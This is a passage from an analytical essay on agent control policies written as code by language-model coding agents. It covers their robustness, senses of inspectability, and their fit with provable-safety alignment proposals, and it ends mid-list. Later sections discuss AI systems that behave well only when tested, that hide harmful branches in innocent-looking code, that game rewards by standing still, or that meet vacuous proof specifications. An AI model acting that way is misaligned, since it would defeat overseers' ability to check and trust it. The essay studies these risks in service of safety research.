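Zhang and colleagues tried a different kind of repair. They first ran their finished programs unchanged in new settings. A coding agent then rewrote each program once, using the old code, the environment's source code and a description of the new setting. The agent could not run anything or see scores.

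| New setting | Success in the original setting | Same program in the new setting | After one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourRooms maze, 5 × 5 view instead of 7 × 7 | 100% | 1% | 98.7% |
| DoorKey maze, 5 × 5 view instead of 7 × 7 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Dynamic Obstacles, 16 × 16 grid instead of 8 × 8 | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Dynamic Obstacles, 6 × 6 grid with random starts | 100% | 15% | 100% |
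| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots, shorter sight | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6, shorter sight | 100% | 6% | 34% |
| 8 Marines against 9, shorter sight | 85% | 4% | 2% |
| 8 Marines against 9, longer sight | 85% | 98% | 71% |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 85% (8 against 9) | could not run | 94% |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 85% (8 against 9) | could not run | 14% |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 85% (8 against 9) | could not run | 0% |

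The FourRooms program failed for the trivial reason that it misread its input. It receives its view as one long list of numbers, and a smaller view moves every square to a different place in that list. Even a view of the whole maze, which should help, cut its success rate to 11%. An ordinary network with a fixed number of inputs could not accept the new list at all. The two maze results therefore show how easily a coding agent can repair an input format, but they provide little evidence about whether the original strategy was robust.

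Changing the sight range in StarCraft is a better test of strategy because it doesn't change the format. The 8-against-9 program relies on guessing which enemy each teammate will shoot, which is hard when a Marine can't see most of its teammates. With shorter sight, the program's win rate fell to 4%, and the rewrite didn't help. The battle was still winnable, since QMIX networks trained with the shorter sight won 95% of their games. Longer sight helped the original program, but the rewrite then lost much of that gain.

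The programs could not run with other army sizes because the length of the observation depends on the number of units. Rewriting them once worked well at 10 against 11, where the enemy has 10% more Marines, compared with 12.5% in the original battle of 8 against 9 and 20% at 5 against 6. But the rewritten programs lost every game at 27 against 30, where the enemy has only 11% more, so the odds don't explain the losses. Coordinating 27 units probably requires different tactics from coordinating eight. A coding agent that could play trial games might have found them, so the 0% win rate after a single rewrite without trial games doesn't show that code can't win at that size.

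### Robust or easy to rewrite

These experiments measure two properties. A program is *robust* if it keeps working in new conditions without any edits, as the Flappy Bird controllers did under stronger gravity. It is *easy to rewrite* if it fails but a coding agent can repair it with little effort, as in FourRooms. The 8-against-9 program was neither robust nor easy to rewrite when its Marines had shorter sight, though only one repair was attempted.

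Rewriting a program helps only if someone notices the failure, works out what has changed and repairs the program before it does serious harm. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the researchers took care of the first two steps by telling the coding agent what the new setting was, and nothing was at stake while it worked. The programs that met the wrong army size stopped with an error, which is easy to notice. The code controlling the Marines with shorter sight kept giving legal orders and lost, and a failure like that can be difficult to notice in the many real jobs that, unlike a game, have no score.

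An autonomous agent needs robustness more than it needs to be easy to rewrite, and it needs more robustness when fewer people are watching it. If a warehouse robot can stop safely and wait for a new program, a policy that is easy to repair may be enough, but a car at speed can't wait. Letting a coding agent rewrite the program automatically would shorten the delay, but the car would then run code that no person had read, which defeats much of the purpose of using a code policy.

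Developers can make programs robust by having them work out an answer for each case instead of storing it. In one of Merler and colleagues' tasks, a robot packs parts onto a small rack. The best program by Opus 5 stored fixed positions for right-angled triangles and had no way to place equilateral ones. Three programs by GPT-6 Astra searched for a suitable position and rotation for every part and solved every case. Developers can also add a fallback. In a different task, a program's success rate rose from 15% to 56% when it tried a second block after failing to grasp the first.

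Developers can also choose programs by how they perform when conditions vary. For one of Zhang and colleagues' ball-and-maze tasks, the coding agent predicted how nine candidate controllers would do if the ball responded to pushes as expected, 10% more strongly or 10% more weakly. It judged each controller by its worst predicted result and chose one that stayed farther from the walls. *COvolve* (2026) goes further. It has a language model write increasingly difficult environments and policies for them, which produces a mixture of policies that works across all the environments. When the model wrote policies directly for the hardest environment, without the easier ones first, they consistently failed.

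Neural policies can also become more robust by adapting while they act. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten (2026) trained a single network to infer from its recent experience how the current vehicle or robot behaves. The network worked reliably with 100 unfamiliar vehicles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and with simulated robots in unfamiliar wind, without any input describing what had changed.

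A program could do something similar by measuring its surroundings as it runs. Coding agents already make such measurements during development. In one of Merler and colleagues' tasks, Opus 5 moved a robot arm holding a cube, compared the cube's actual positions with the predicted ones, and adjusted six numbers in its model of the arm. This reduced the typical error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres. If the finished program repeated this measurement before each job, it could adjust to a slightly different arm. It could also stop and alert people if its predictions were still wrong after the adjustment, so they could rewrite it before it did damage.

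## When a large program can still be inspected

Anyone who gets such an alert has to read the program before repairing it or approving a coding agent's repair. This takes seconds for the two-line CartPole rule. According to premise 3, reading remains practical for programs large enough to handle demanding tasks. Whether that is true depends on what the reader wants to learn, because a program can be easy to follow in one respect and nearly impossible in another.

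### Four senses of "inspectable"

Many later definitions build on Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton calls the transparency of a whole model *simulatability* and the transparency of its parts *decomposability*, and treats the transparency of the training algorithm separately. An autonomous agent also meets situations that nobody has tried, so readers want to predict its behaviour there and, when the stakes are high, to prove something about it. A program can therefore be inspectable in four senses:

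- *Simulation*: a reader can work through the rule and get the action for a given observation.
- *Understanding the parts*: a reader can say what each input, number and block of code is for.
- *Prediction*: a reader can foresee, without running the program, how the agent will behave in untested states.
- *Proof*: a reader or a piece of software can show that a statement holds for every state in some range.

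The CartPole rule does well on all four. For example, if the pole leans left and is swinging left, the angle and the angular velocity are both negative, so their sum is negative and the rule always pushes left. This proves which way the rule pushes, but not that the cart stays on the track, which also depends on the physics.

A larger program can be inspectable in some of the four senses but not others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats simulation as the most demanding level of transparency, since a model that people can simulate must also have parts they can understand. But a model with understandable parts can still be too large to simulate, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a very large set of simple rules. Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping models small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*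 (2026), for instance, limits the depth of its decision trees.

Researchers can test some aspects of inspectability on people. In the survey from *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), people read formulas and answered multiple-choice questions about the output. They also answered questions about how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. The same kinds of questions would work for a code policy.

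### Measuring readability without readers

Surveys are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tried to measure interpretability without them in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They fitted about 40,000 smaller policies to imitate trained neural policies for 16 tasks. The smaller policies were linear rules, decision trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small neural networks. They then *unfolded* these policies, rewriting them as plain Python with all the arithmetic spelled out. They used the time needed to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of simulating a step, and the file size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

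The two measures can give different rankings. A full decision tree with six levels contains 63 questions, but each observation passes through only six of them. Trees were therefore more readable than networks when judged by time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by size.

When calls to software libraries were not unfolded, policies of very different sizes got almost the same readability score, because each call hides the arithmetic behind it. Judging a code policy by its length can therefore be misleading, since one short line of Python can set off thousands of operations.

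The number of quantities in the observation was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. Fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 quantities, and HalfCheetah, which has 17. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180.

Both measures ignore names and comments, which matter a lot to human readers. Kohler and colleagues' method also handles loops poorly, because a loop's unfolded length can change from one step to the next. Language models often use loops, so the method does not yet suit most of the programs they write.

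### How fast programs grow

Kuang and colleagues tracked the size of their Atari programs by line count and *cyclomatic complexity*, Thomas McCabe's 1976 measure of the number of independent paths through a program. For a function built from yes-or-no tests, it equals the number of tests plus one. The figures below seem to omit the added one, since they match the number of tests in the published Pong programs.

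| Game | Lines, first and best program | Complexity, first and best | Deepest nesting of tests, first and best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 49, 131 | 2, 16 | 1, 2 |
| Breakout | 95, 125 | 5, 24 | 1, 3 |
| Space Invaders | 117, 146 | 20, 28 | 3, 3 |

The line counts include notes that describe each function. Without them, the Pong program grew from 16 lines to about 65.

A person can still work through the final Pong program by hand. Suppose the ball is 80 pixels from the paddle's column and approaching at 4 pixels per step. It is 100 pixels below the top of the screen and falling at 6 pixels per step. Without a wall in the way, it would reach the column in 20 steps, at 100 + 20 × 6 = 220 pixels from the top. The bottom wall is at 190, so the program reflects the path and gets 2 × 190 − 220 = 160. It then holds the paddle still if the paddle's centre is within 4 × 80/70 + 3, or about 7.6,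 pixels of 160.

Understanding the parts is harder, because one of the labels is wrong. When the paddle is below its target, the program returns action 2, which the notes call "move down". Action 2 must move the paddle up, because the program won 21 to 0 and moving down would take the paddle away from the ball. The researchers wrote the wrong label in the starting notes, and the language model kept it. A reader who trusted it would misunderstand which way the program moves the paddle.

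### Why behaviours outnumber lines

A function with ten yes-or-no tests in a row, each of which may change a number, has about 20 lines and a complexity of 11, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes through it. On a smaller scale, the Pong program makes three adjustments in a row, which produce eight versions of the tolerance, and then chooses among three actions.

Loops increase the number of routes much faster. If the same ten tests run once for each of five objects, the text grows by one line, but the number of routes per step rises to 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. The loop that calculates bounces in the Pong program has no fixed number of rounds, because it repeats until the predicted height lies between the walls.

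**Stored state** makes the action depend on the past. If an agent receives one yes-or-no signal at each step, a program without memory has two cases to handle, however long the game lasts. With enough memory, the program could respond differently to each of the million or so possible histories of 20 steps.

The StarCraft program that Zhang and colleagues wrote for 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots stores 15 values for each of the eight units. The short excerpt in their main text, which contains rules for retreating and choosing targets, uses only two of them, the current step and the time of the last shot. Some of the rest record where hidden enemies were last seen, and others control a search that sweeps the map in lanes when a unit has lost sight of the enemy. The program also contains branches for three other battles, which never run in this one, so a reader first has to work out which lines matter.

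The number of routes overstates the difficulty, though, because many routes are impossible or lead to the same action. A reader can also prove something about every route without listing them all. In the Pong program, for example, the tolerance starts at no more than 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 pixels, and every later adjustment makes it smaller. So whenever the program has a target and the paddle's centre is at least 11 pixels from it, the paddle must move.

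### Four hard cases

Some programs are difficult for reasons other than length. The table rates four of them on each sense of "inspectable".

| Program | Simulate one step | Understand the parts | Predict untested states | Prove a property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight matrix (HalfCheetah) | With a calculator | Features yes, weights no | Poorly | Simple limits |
| Planner (Ant) | No | Yes | Its aim, but not its movements | A limit on its corrections |
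| 86 memorised actions (Montezuma's Revenge) | Yes | Button presses yes, reasons no | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel regression (HalfCheetah) | No | Method yes, numbers no | Only far from its data | Little |

#### A fitted weight matrix

The HalfCheetah controller by Ahmed and colleagues rescales 14 named features and multiplies them by 84 weights at every step. The weights are hard to interpret, even though each feature is easy to understand, because the features overlap. For example, forward speed appears once alone and once multiplied by the body's tilt. The effect of speed on a motor therefore depends on both weights and the current tilt, so a positive weight on speed alone doesn't guarantee that more speed raises the motor's command.

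Predicting the gait is even harder, because it results from hundreds of these small responses acting on a moving body. Proving limits on a command is much easier, because a weighted sum is largest when every feature with a positive weight is at its maximum and every feature with a negative weight is at its minimum. For example, if a command is 2a − 3b and both features lie between −1 and 1, its largest possible value is 5, when a is 1 and b is −1.

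Weights interfere less with inspection when a policy uses them only to choose among familiar rules. *Scheduling That Speaks* prints a factory scheduling policy that uses two weighted sums of five measures to pick one of three standard rules. If all five measures are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, which is positive, so the factory works first on the job with the most work remaining. If the share of available machines then rises to 1, the first sum falls to −0.185 and the second is positive, so the factory switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining. A manager can check this with a calculator and knows what each rule does, but still can't tell from the weights why the factory should switch.

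#### A planner

A reader can understand the basic gait of the Ant program in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, the way it generates plans and the formula that scores them. But nobody could simulate a step of the program by hand, because it tests dozens of random plans in a physics simulator before each action. The scoring formula shows what the program optimizes, but the movements come from the search over plans.

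The code also guarantees that no correction exceeds a fixed size, apparently 0.12 in one version, on a scale where motor commands run from −1 to 1. If the gait's command is 0.30, the final command must lie between 0.18 and 0.42. A reader can confirm this limit from about ten lines of code without understanding the simulator.

#### Memorised actions

The Montezuma's Revenge program is the easiest of the four to simulate, since the reader only has to look up the next entry in a list. Its actions are also easy to predict because they barely depend on the screen. If the game never varies, a single run is enough to prove the result.

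But the list doesn't include the reason for each action, such as that one jump avoids a skull and another reaches a ladder, so a reader who wanted to repair the route would have to watch the game. The reader can still tell from the code that the program will probably fail if anything in the game shifts by a few steps, which wouldn't be clear from the score of 400.

#### Kernel regression

Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah program for recorded data is Python in form and a statistical model in substance. In the kernel ridge regression that Codex fitted to ten recorded runs of 1,000 steps each, the action in a state $s$ is a weighted sum over recorded states $s_i$:

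$$\text{action}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, k(\lVert s - s_i \rVert)$$

The kernel $k$ measures similarity and shrinks as the distance between two states grows. Codex chose a kernel from the Matérn family, one common member of which is

$$k(d) = \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,d}{\ell}\right) e^{-\sqrt{3}\,d/\ell}$$

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. This kernel equals 1 for identical states, 0.48 at a distance of ℓ and 0.03 at 3ℓ. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients $\alpha_i$ to reproduce the recorded actions, and the "ridge" part penalises large coefficients.

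If the program uses all 10,000 recorded states, it needs those states and 60,000 coefficients, one per state for each of the six motors. A PPO network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,702 parameters on this task. The program was supposed to be more readable than the network, but it would contain about ten times as many fitted numbers.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* counts nearest-neighbour methods as transparent at the level of the algorithm because they follow a clear procedure of finding the most similar example and copying its answer. Kernel regression also has a clear procedure, but its coefficients are not recorded actions, so no single example explains the result. A reader can predict that the motor commands will approach a constant far from the data, where every term fades, but has to run the program to find out what it does near the data.

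Two related programs show that a policy built to predict recorded actions can perform badly even when its design seems reasonable. Zhang and colleagues compared two regression policies for the one-legged Hopper. The first used 48,000 reference states from long recordings with high rewards and scored 45.8. The second used 24,000, most of them chosen because good rewards followed, and scored 12.5. For Walker2d, Codex selected a regression that predicted recorded actions more accurately in the states followed by high rewards, but the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes.

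Codex's instructions for these tasks banned neural networks but allowed other statistical models, which can also be hard to read. Banning networks therefore doesn't guarantee a readable policy. Developers who want one have to ask for it separately, for example by limiting how many fitted numbers a program may contain.

### The possible trade-off

These cases suggest that programs may become harder to read as they close the performance gap with neural policies. On Ant, the written gait scored about half as much as the gait with a planner. The StarCraft battle that code lost to QMIX also produced some of the most obscure rules, such as one specifying a move for a single Marine on one particular step.

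The pattern isn't universal. In a simulated turbulent channel, a formula with two main weights beat the best network. Kohler and colleagues found that the best compromise between readability and reward varied by task. On LunarLander, a small network offered the best balance, and policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward. On Pong, a decision tree offered the best balance, and the least readable policies could not solve the game. But on MuJoCo and most Atari games, the small policies scored well below the networks they imitated.

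A trade-off therefore seems most likely when a task has many inputs or needs many precise numbers. However, the evidence for code written by language models comes from individual programs, and a more readable program could sometimes match the score of the highest-scoring one.

### Ways to keep large programs readable

**Modular structure** can reduce the number of routes a reader has to consider. Two blocks with ten yes-or-no tests each have 1,024 × 1,024 joint routes, or about a million. If the first block passes only one number to the second, a reader can study them separately and consider just 2,048 routes. Kuang and colleagues' Pong program, with its separate functions, works this way. Weng credits the Ant program's success partly to its separate modules for rhythm, posture, contact and correction. These are only examples of modular programs, and neither includes a test of whether modularity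 made the program easier for people to understand.

Regression tests protect known abilities, but developers can run the same tests on a neural network, so they give code no advantage. They also cover only situations that someone has thought of.

**Simplification after each gain** has a little evidence behind it. For the 57 Atari games, Weng instructed Codex to simplify the program after every new best score and keep the simpler version only if the score held. Weng doesn't report how much shorter the programs became. Kuang and colleagues' Breakout program shrank from 134 to 125 lines between its middle and best versions, but its complexity stayed at 24, so it lost no conditional tests. Checking only the score is risky because a simplification could remove a rule for a rare emergency that never came up in the test games.

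Formal verification has the strongest evidence, but that evidence comes from small policies. Verification software searches for a state, within given limits, in which the policy would choose a forbidden action. For LunarLander, a developer might check whether the craft can push itself toward the ground when already low. If the search establishes that no such state exists, the developer has a proof that the policy never does this within those limits.

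Kohler and colleagues timed proofs about linear rules and small networks for four simulated robots, using 500 random questions per task. The proofs took about two seconds or less on average. The largest networks had two hidden layers of 16 units, or about 660 parameters for the HalfCheetah robot. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that the computation needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and their measurements fit this pattern. In 2018 Bastani and colleagues proved a stronger result, that a decision tree never loses at a toy version of Pong. This was possible because the game's physics were simple enough to include in the proof.

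Those results don't carry over directly to the StarCraft program, whose actions depend on loops and stored values. A proof about such a program has to cover every history that could lead to the current state. Choosing what to prove is also difficult. Kohler and colleagues used random questions because nobody has a general way to list the questions that would cover every risk. Developers might do better to put a simple, provable limit on what a complicated program can do, such as the cap on the Ant planner's corrections.

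Language models could make long programs practical to inspect by reading them. In 2024, Bashir and colleagues proposed measuring how readable a policy is by having a language model explain it. Kohler and colleagues considered this too slow for tens of thousands of policies, but speed matters much less to someone checking one important program.

A fluent explanation can still be wrong, like the mistaken comment in Ahmed and colleagues' Pong controller. Developers can catch some of these errors by asking the reading model which action the program will choose in each of a few hundred new states, then running the program to check. This would test whether the model can simulate single steps, but it would be much weaker evidence of whether the model can predict what the agent does over a whole episode.

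## What follows for alignment strategies based on interpretable design

Some alignment researchers want developers to build powerful AI systems in a form that people can understand, or prove things about, instead of training opaque systems and explaining them afterwards. Code policies look well suited to this. But the best-known proposals date from 2018 to 2024, before most of the experiments with code policies, and nobody seems to have published an alignment strategy built around such policies. Any implications of the experiments for these proposals are therefore inferences.

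### Understandable parts and provable programs

The oldest of these proposals concerns predictive models rather than agents. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models simple enough to understand from the start. The usual alternative is to train a black box and then fit a second model to explain it. The second model can't match the first everywhere, or the first would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases it gets wrong.

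Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate.

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to become understandable, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Readable state meets that condition, but it isn't enough for agents: in MuJoCo, small readable policies still fell well short of trained networks. One likely reason is that an agent's actions determine what it faces next, so small errors build up, whereas when a model makes predictions about defendants, an error in one case doesn't change the next.

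*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, applies a similar idea to general AI. Conjecture proposed building systems out of parts that people understand and keeping the systems' abilities within a roughly human range. Such a system should be good at chess for the same reasons that people are. Conjecture called any computation that works for unknown reasons "Magic". Developers would use as little of it as possible and track where it is, much as Rust programmers mark code as "unsafe" when the language's usual guarantees don't apply. A code policy that calls a small neural network for vision would fit this description if the network were marked as Magic. Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, and in March 2026 its founder, Connor Leahy, announced that the project was coming to an end.

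In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) rely on proof more than on human understanding. They want AI to discover useful algorithms and write them as *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. Computers would run only code that has such a proof. People would keep control of the specification and of the program that checks proofs. This is practical because a proof that is very hard to find can still be easy to check. One working proof checker is only 300 lines of Python.

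Advocates of provably safe AI expect that the deployed programs generally won't be neural networks. They argue that networks are better than other software at learning but have no special advantage once learning is over, so verified code that does the same job should perform as well. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) draws an analogy with a researcher who finds a better way to steer a rocket. People would ask for the algorithm as code and check it, rather than put the researcher on board to steer.

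Language models have quickly improved at writing proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tested whether they could write programs with proofs from 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These results are for 2025 models, so current ones probably do better. But the benchmark supplies the specifications, and writing the specification may be the hardest part of verifying an agent that acts in the world.

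*Guaranteed safe AI* addresses that part directly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that people can audit.

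The agent may be a neural network, so this proposal doesn't strictly require interpretability. Its supporters distrust testing because every test assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without a failure, for example, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

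Dalrymple later directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) based on the same idea. In November 2025 the programme cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. Six months later Ammann, who now directs the programme, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that countries were less likely to agree in time to run powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

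### Alternatives that keep the neural network

Other researchers try to make neural networks themselves easier to check by working out which parts of a trained network carry out which computations, an approach called *mechanistic interpretability*. If it succeeded, developers could keep the performance of deep RL and still inspect the result, and code policies would lose much of their appeal. Tegmark and Omohundro count on it as a second source of verified code. *Provably Safe AI*, an earlier talk with the same title as Tegmark's, gives a toy example from 2023. Software examined a small network that had learned to add numbers, automatically turned the network's method into Python, and then proved in Dafny that the method works for all numbers, including ones outside the training set.

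Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called mechanistic interpretability a misguided quest in May 2025, arguing that systems as complex as large neural networks are unlikely to have explanations short enough for a person to grasp. The same doubt applies to code policies, since some skills may have no short program.

Developers can also train a network to be readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in Python with the right kind of quotation mark. The part that remained, called a *circuit*, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit for the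 same task in an ordinary model with similar overall accuracy. When they instead deleted the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed, which shows that the model relied on the circuit for that task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. But one weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each, so explaining each weight doesn't yet explain what the model will do. Readers of the fitted HalfCheetah controller face a similar problem.

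Sparse models also give up some capability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny for a language model. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with *bridges* that translate between the two, so that people could study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one.

Sparse transformers can process any text, but nobody has yet built a large one that people can read. Code policies have nearly the opposite weakness, since one can already play a full strategy game but can play only the game it was written for.

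Code can also restrict a neural agent without replacing it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to translate written instructions into formal rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions. These rules limit how another language-model agent may use its tools. In a test with medical records, the generated rules covered much more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. The agent still chooses its own actions, and the rules can block only the actions that someone thought to forbid.

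### What code policies would add

If code policies scaled to demanding tasks and stayed inspectable, they would supply something that each of the four proposals lacks, but they would not make any proposal complete.

| Strategy | What code policies would supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models (Rudin) | Readable rules for agents as well as for predictions | A limit on length and on fitted numbers |
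| Cognitive emulation (Conjecture) | Parts that people can follow | A reason to think the program's abilities stay within a human range |
| Provably safe systems (Tegmark and Omohundro) | The program to be proved safe | The specification and the proof |
| Guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple and colleagues) | An agent that is easier to verify | The world model and the specification |

The experiments support a narrower claim, that code policies work best with readable state and clear rewards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) anticipates such a limit. It lists converting learned knowledge into verified code as a research direction, but notes that this also reduces what a system can do. For example, a physicist could program a new method for steering a rocket, but not how they recognise their own mother.

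Even this smaller version could be useful. Ammann lists power grids, supply chains, medical devices and industrial processes among the possible applications of verified AI. People already describe many of these jobs in named quantities such as voltages, stock levels and doses. A readable controller for a power grid would be worth having even if no one solved alignment for more general systems.

### General agents would remain

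Code policies do not replace the systems that worry alignment researchers most, which are general language-model agents that read documents, write software, use accounts and pursue goals over many hours. A code policy needs a known set of inputs and actions, and the loop that revises it needs a score. A request such as "find out why sales fell and fix it" provides none of these. In their survey of code in AI agents, Fu and colleagues similarly treat human intentions and raw perception as things that code can work with but not replace.

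Tegmark answers that people don't need such agents for most of what they want from AI. A strong model could write controllable tools that help cure diseases or explore space. He also conjectures that more intelligent systems can put a larger share of their knowledge into code, just as a person can write down some of what they know and a cat can't write down any.

The rapid improvement of code policies from one generation of models to the next fits this conjecture, but is weak evidence for it, because the coding agents were not exporting a skill they already had. Codex, for example, wrote its Breakout program by combining general knowledge with trial and error, as a human programmer would, rather than by playing the game expertly and then writing down how. Nobody has measured what share of a model's own abilities it can turn into programs.

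Tool-building also relies on a general agent during development. The coding agents that wrote the best policies worked for hours with little supervision, so they are the kind of system that causes concern. A related problem, which Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge, is that a system might be able to turn all its knowledge into code only once it is as capable as a human, and some researchers think that would already be too late.

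### Whether developers would choose the safer design

A safe design does little good if developers prefer a stronger, less safe one. Conjecture concedes that its approach is a slower route to general AI. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to build verified software but argues that this approach can't replace work on the safety of general AI, partly because it is uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect guaranteed safe systems to remain competitive, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance.

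The experiments suggest that whether code policies are competitive depends on the task. For small StarCraft battles and fluid control, developers might choose code for its performance and low running cost, even if they weren't thinking about safety. For walking robots and chess, a developer who insisted on plain code would sell a worse product.

The risk of being copied, as well as performance, gives companies a commercial reason to avoid interpretable designs. Rudin points out that companies earn money from black boxes because customers can't copy them, and a three-rule model would be hard to sell. A controller that inspectors can easily read is also easy for competitors to copy.

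Companies competing to move quickly could adopt code policies because they are cheap, then skip the reading that was supposed to make them safe. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an agent wrote a StarCraft program for about $17. Hiring an expert to spend a day reading that program would cost many times as much.

Regulators could require interpretable design. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval, in which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it. A national regulator could apply such a rule to medical devices or power grids without waiting for other countries. For the most powerful general systems, one country's rule might only move development elsewhere, and Ammann's doubts about an international agreement are a reason not to rely on regulation for those systems.

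### Programs from an author nobody can read

A language model's reasons for writing a line of code are as opaque as its reasons for anything else it does. If the model has made a mistake, or has aims of its own, the program may contain a flaw that looks harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people should check the program rather than the model that wrote it, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. This is the best argument for putting a program between a powerful model and the world.

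Interpretable design works less well when people check a program by reading it. In the Underhanded C Contest, held several times between 2005 and 2015, programmers competed to write short programs that looked innocent but did something harmful. Their entries show that skilled people can hide a fault in code meant for close inspection. A language model that writes a long program has many more places to hide one. The StarCraft program's branches for three other battles were harmless, but a harmful branch that waits for a rare event would look much the same.

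Fixed programs can also cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose engine software detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Road measurements exposed the difference, and researchers later found the code responsible. Regulators might have found that code years earlier if they had been able to study the software first, but if the software had been a neural network, there might have been no such lines to find.

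Proofs are harder to game than tests because they cover every case rather than only some. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker therefore gives AI systems feedback that is much harder to exploit. The weak point then becomes the specification, which is the statement being proved. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), which examines such failures in code written by language models, mentions checks for missing specifications, trivially true ones and commands that switch the proof off.

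For an agent, an empty guarantee might be "the lander never fires its engine toward the ground below ten metres". A program that never fires the engine meets this guarantee but still crashes the lander. The remedy is for people to write the specification, or at least read it carefully. Ammann expects this to become the main human task as AI takes over the proofs, because any remaining error will be in the specification or its underlying assumptions.

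### What neither the code nor the proof contains

An agent can follow clear rules in pursuit of a bad objective. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this gap between what people specify and what they intend as a central reason for concern about advanced AI. Writing the policy as code doesn't close the gap, because the objective is usually in the reward that shaped the program during training, not in the program itself.

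Ahmed and colleagues' Hopper controller earned most of its points by standing still. A reader could not tell from its features or weights that standing still is rewarded, and checking the distance covered reveals the problem more quickly than reading the code does.

More explicit rules can mislead in a subtler way. For example, a warehouse robot might have the rule "take the shortest free route". Every reader will understand it, but few will realise that the shortest route blocks a fire exit, because the program doesn't represent the exit. Inspecting the program would reveal this problem only to a reader who also knows the building.

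Readable code makes some bad objectives easier to notice. A reader can see which quantities a program ignores, such as the cart's position in the CartPole rule, and question the omission. If a program has a built-in planner, its objective is written in the code as a formula.

Critics raise a similar problem about proofs. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about an AI system in the real world. The problem is extreme in biology, where Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they make anything. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this kind of proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

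One supporter of provably safe AI, replying to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* on the forum LessWrong, accepts most of its specific points but argues that verification is still worth pursuing, because AI will soon bring both stronger attackers and much better mathematics. Each side has a good case for different tasks. Verification has already worked for software, which has exact rules. Ammann cites components such as seL4, a verified core for operating systems, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Proving that a robot's arm never moves faster than a set speed would prevent many injuries and needs only a model of the arm, whereas proving that the robot will never injure anyone would need a model of people as well as of the robot.

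### Write, check and deploy

These objections leave room for a narrower use of code policies, in which a capable model writes a controller but never operates it.

1. People describe the task, the limits the controller must respect and the conditions in which it will work.
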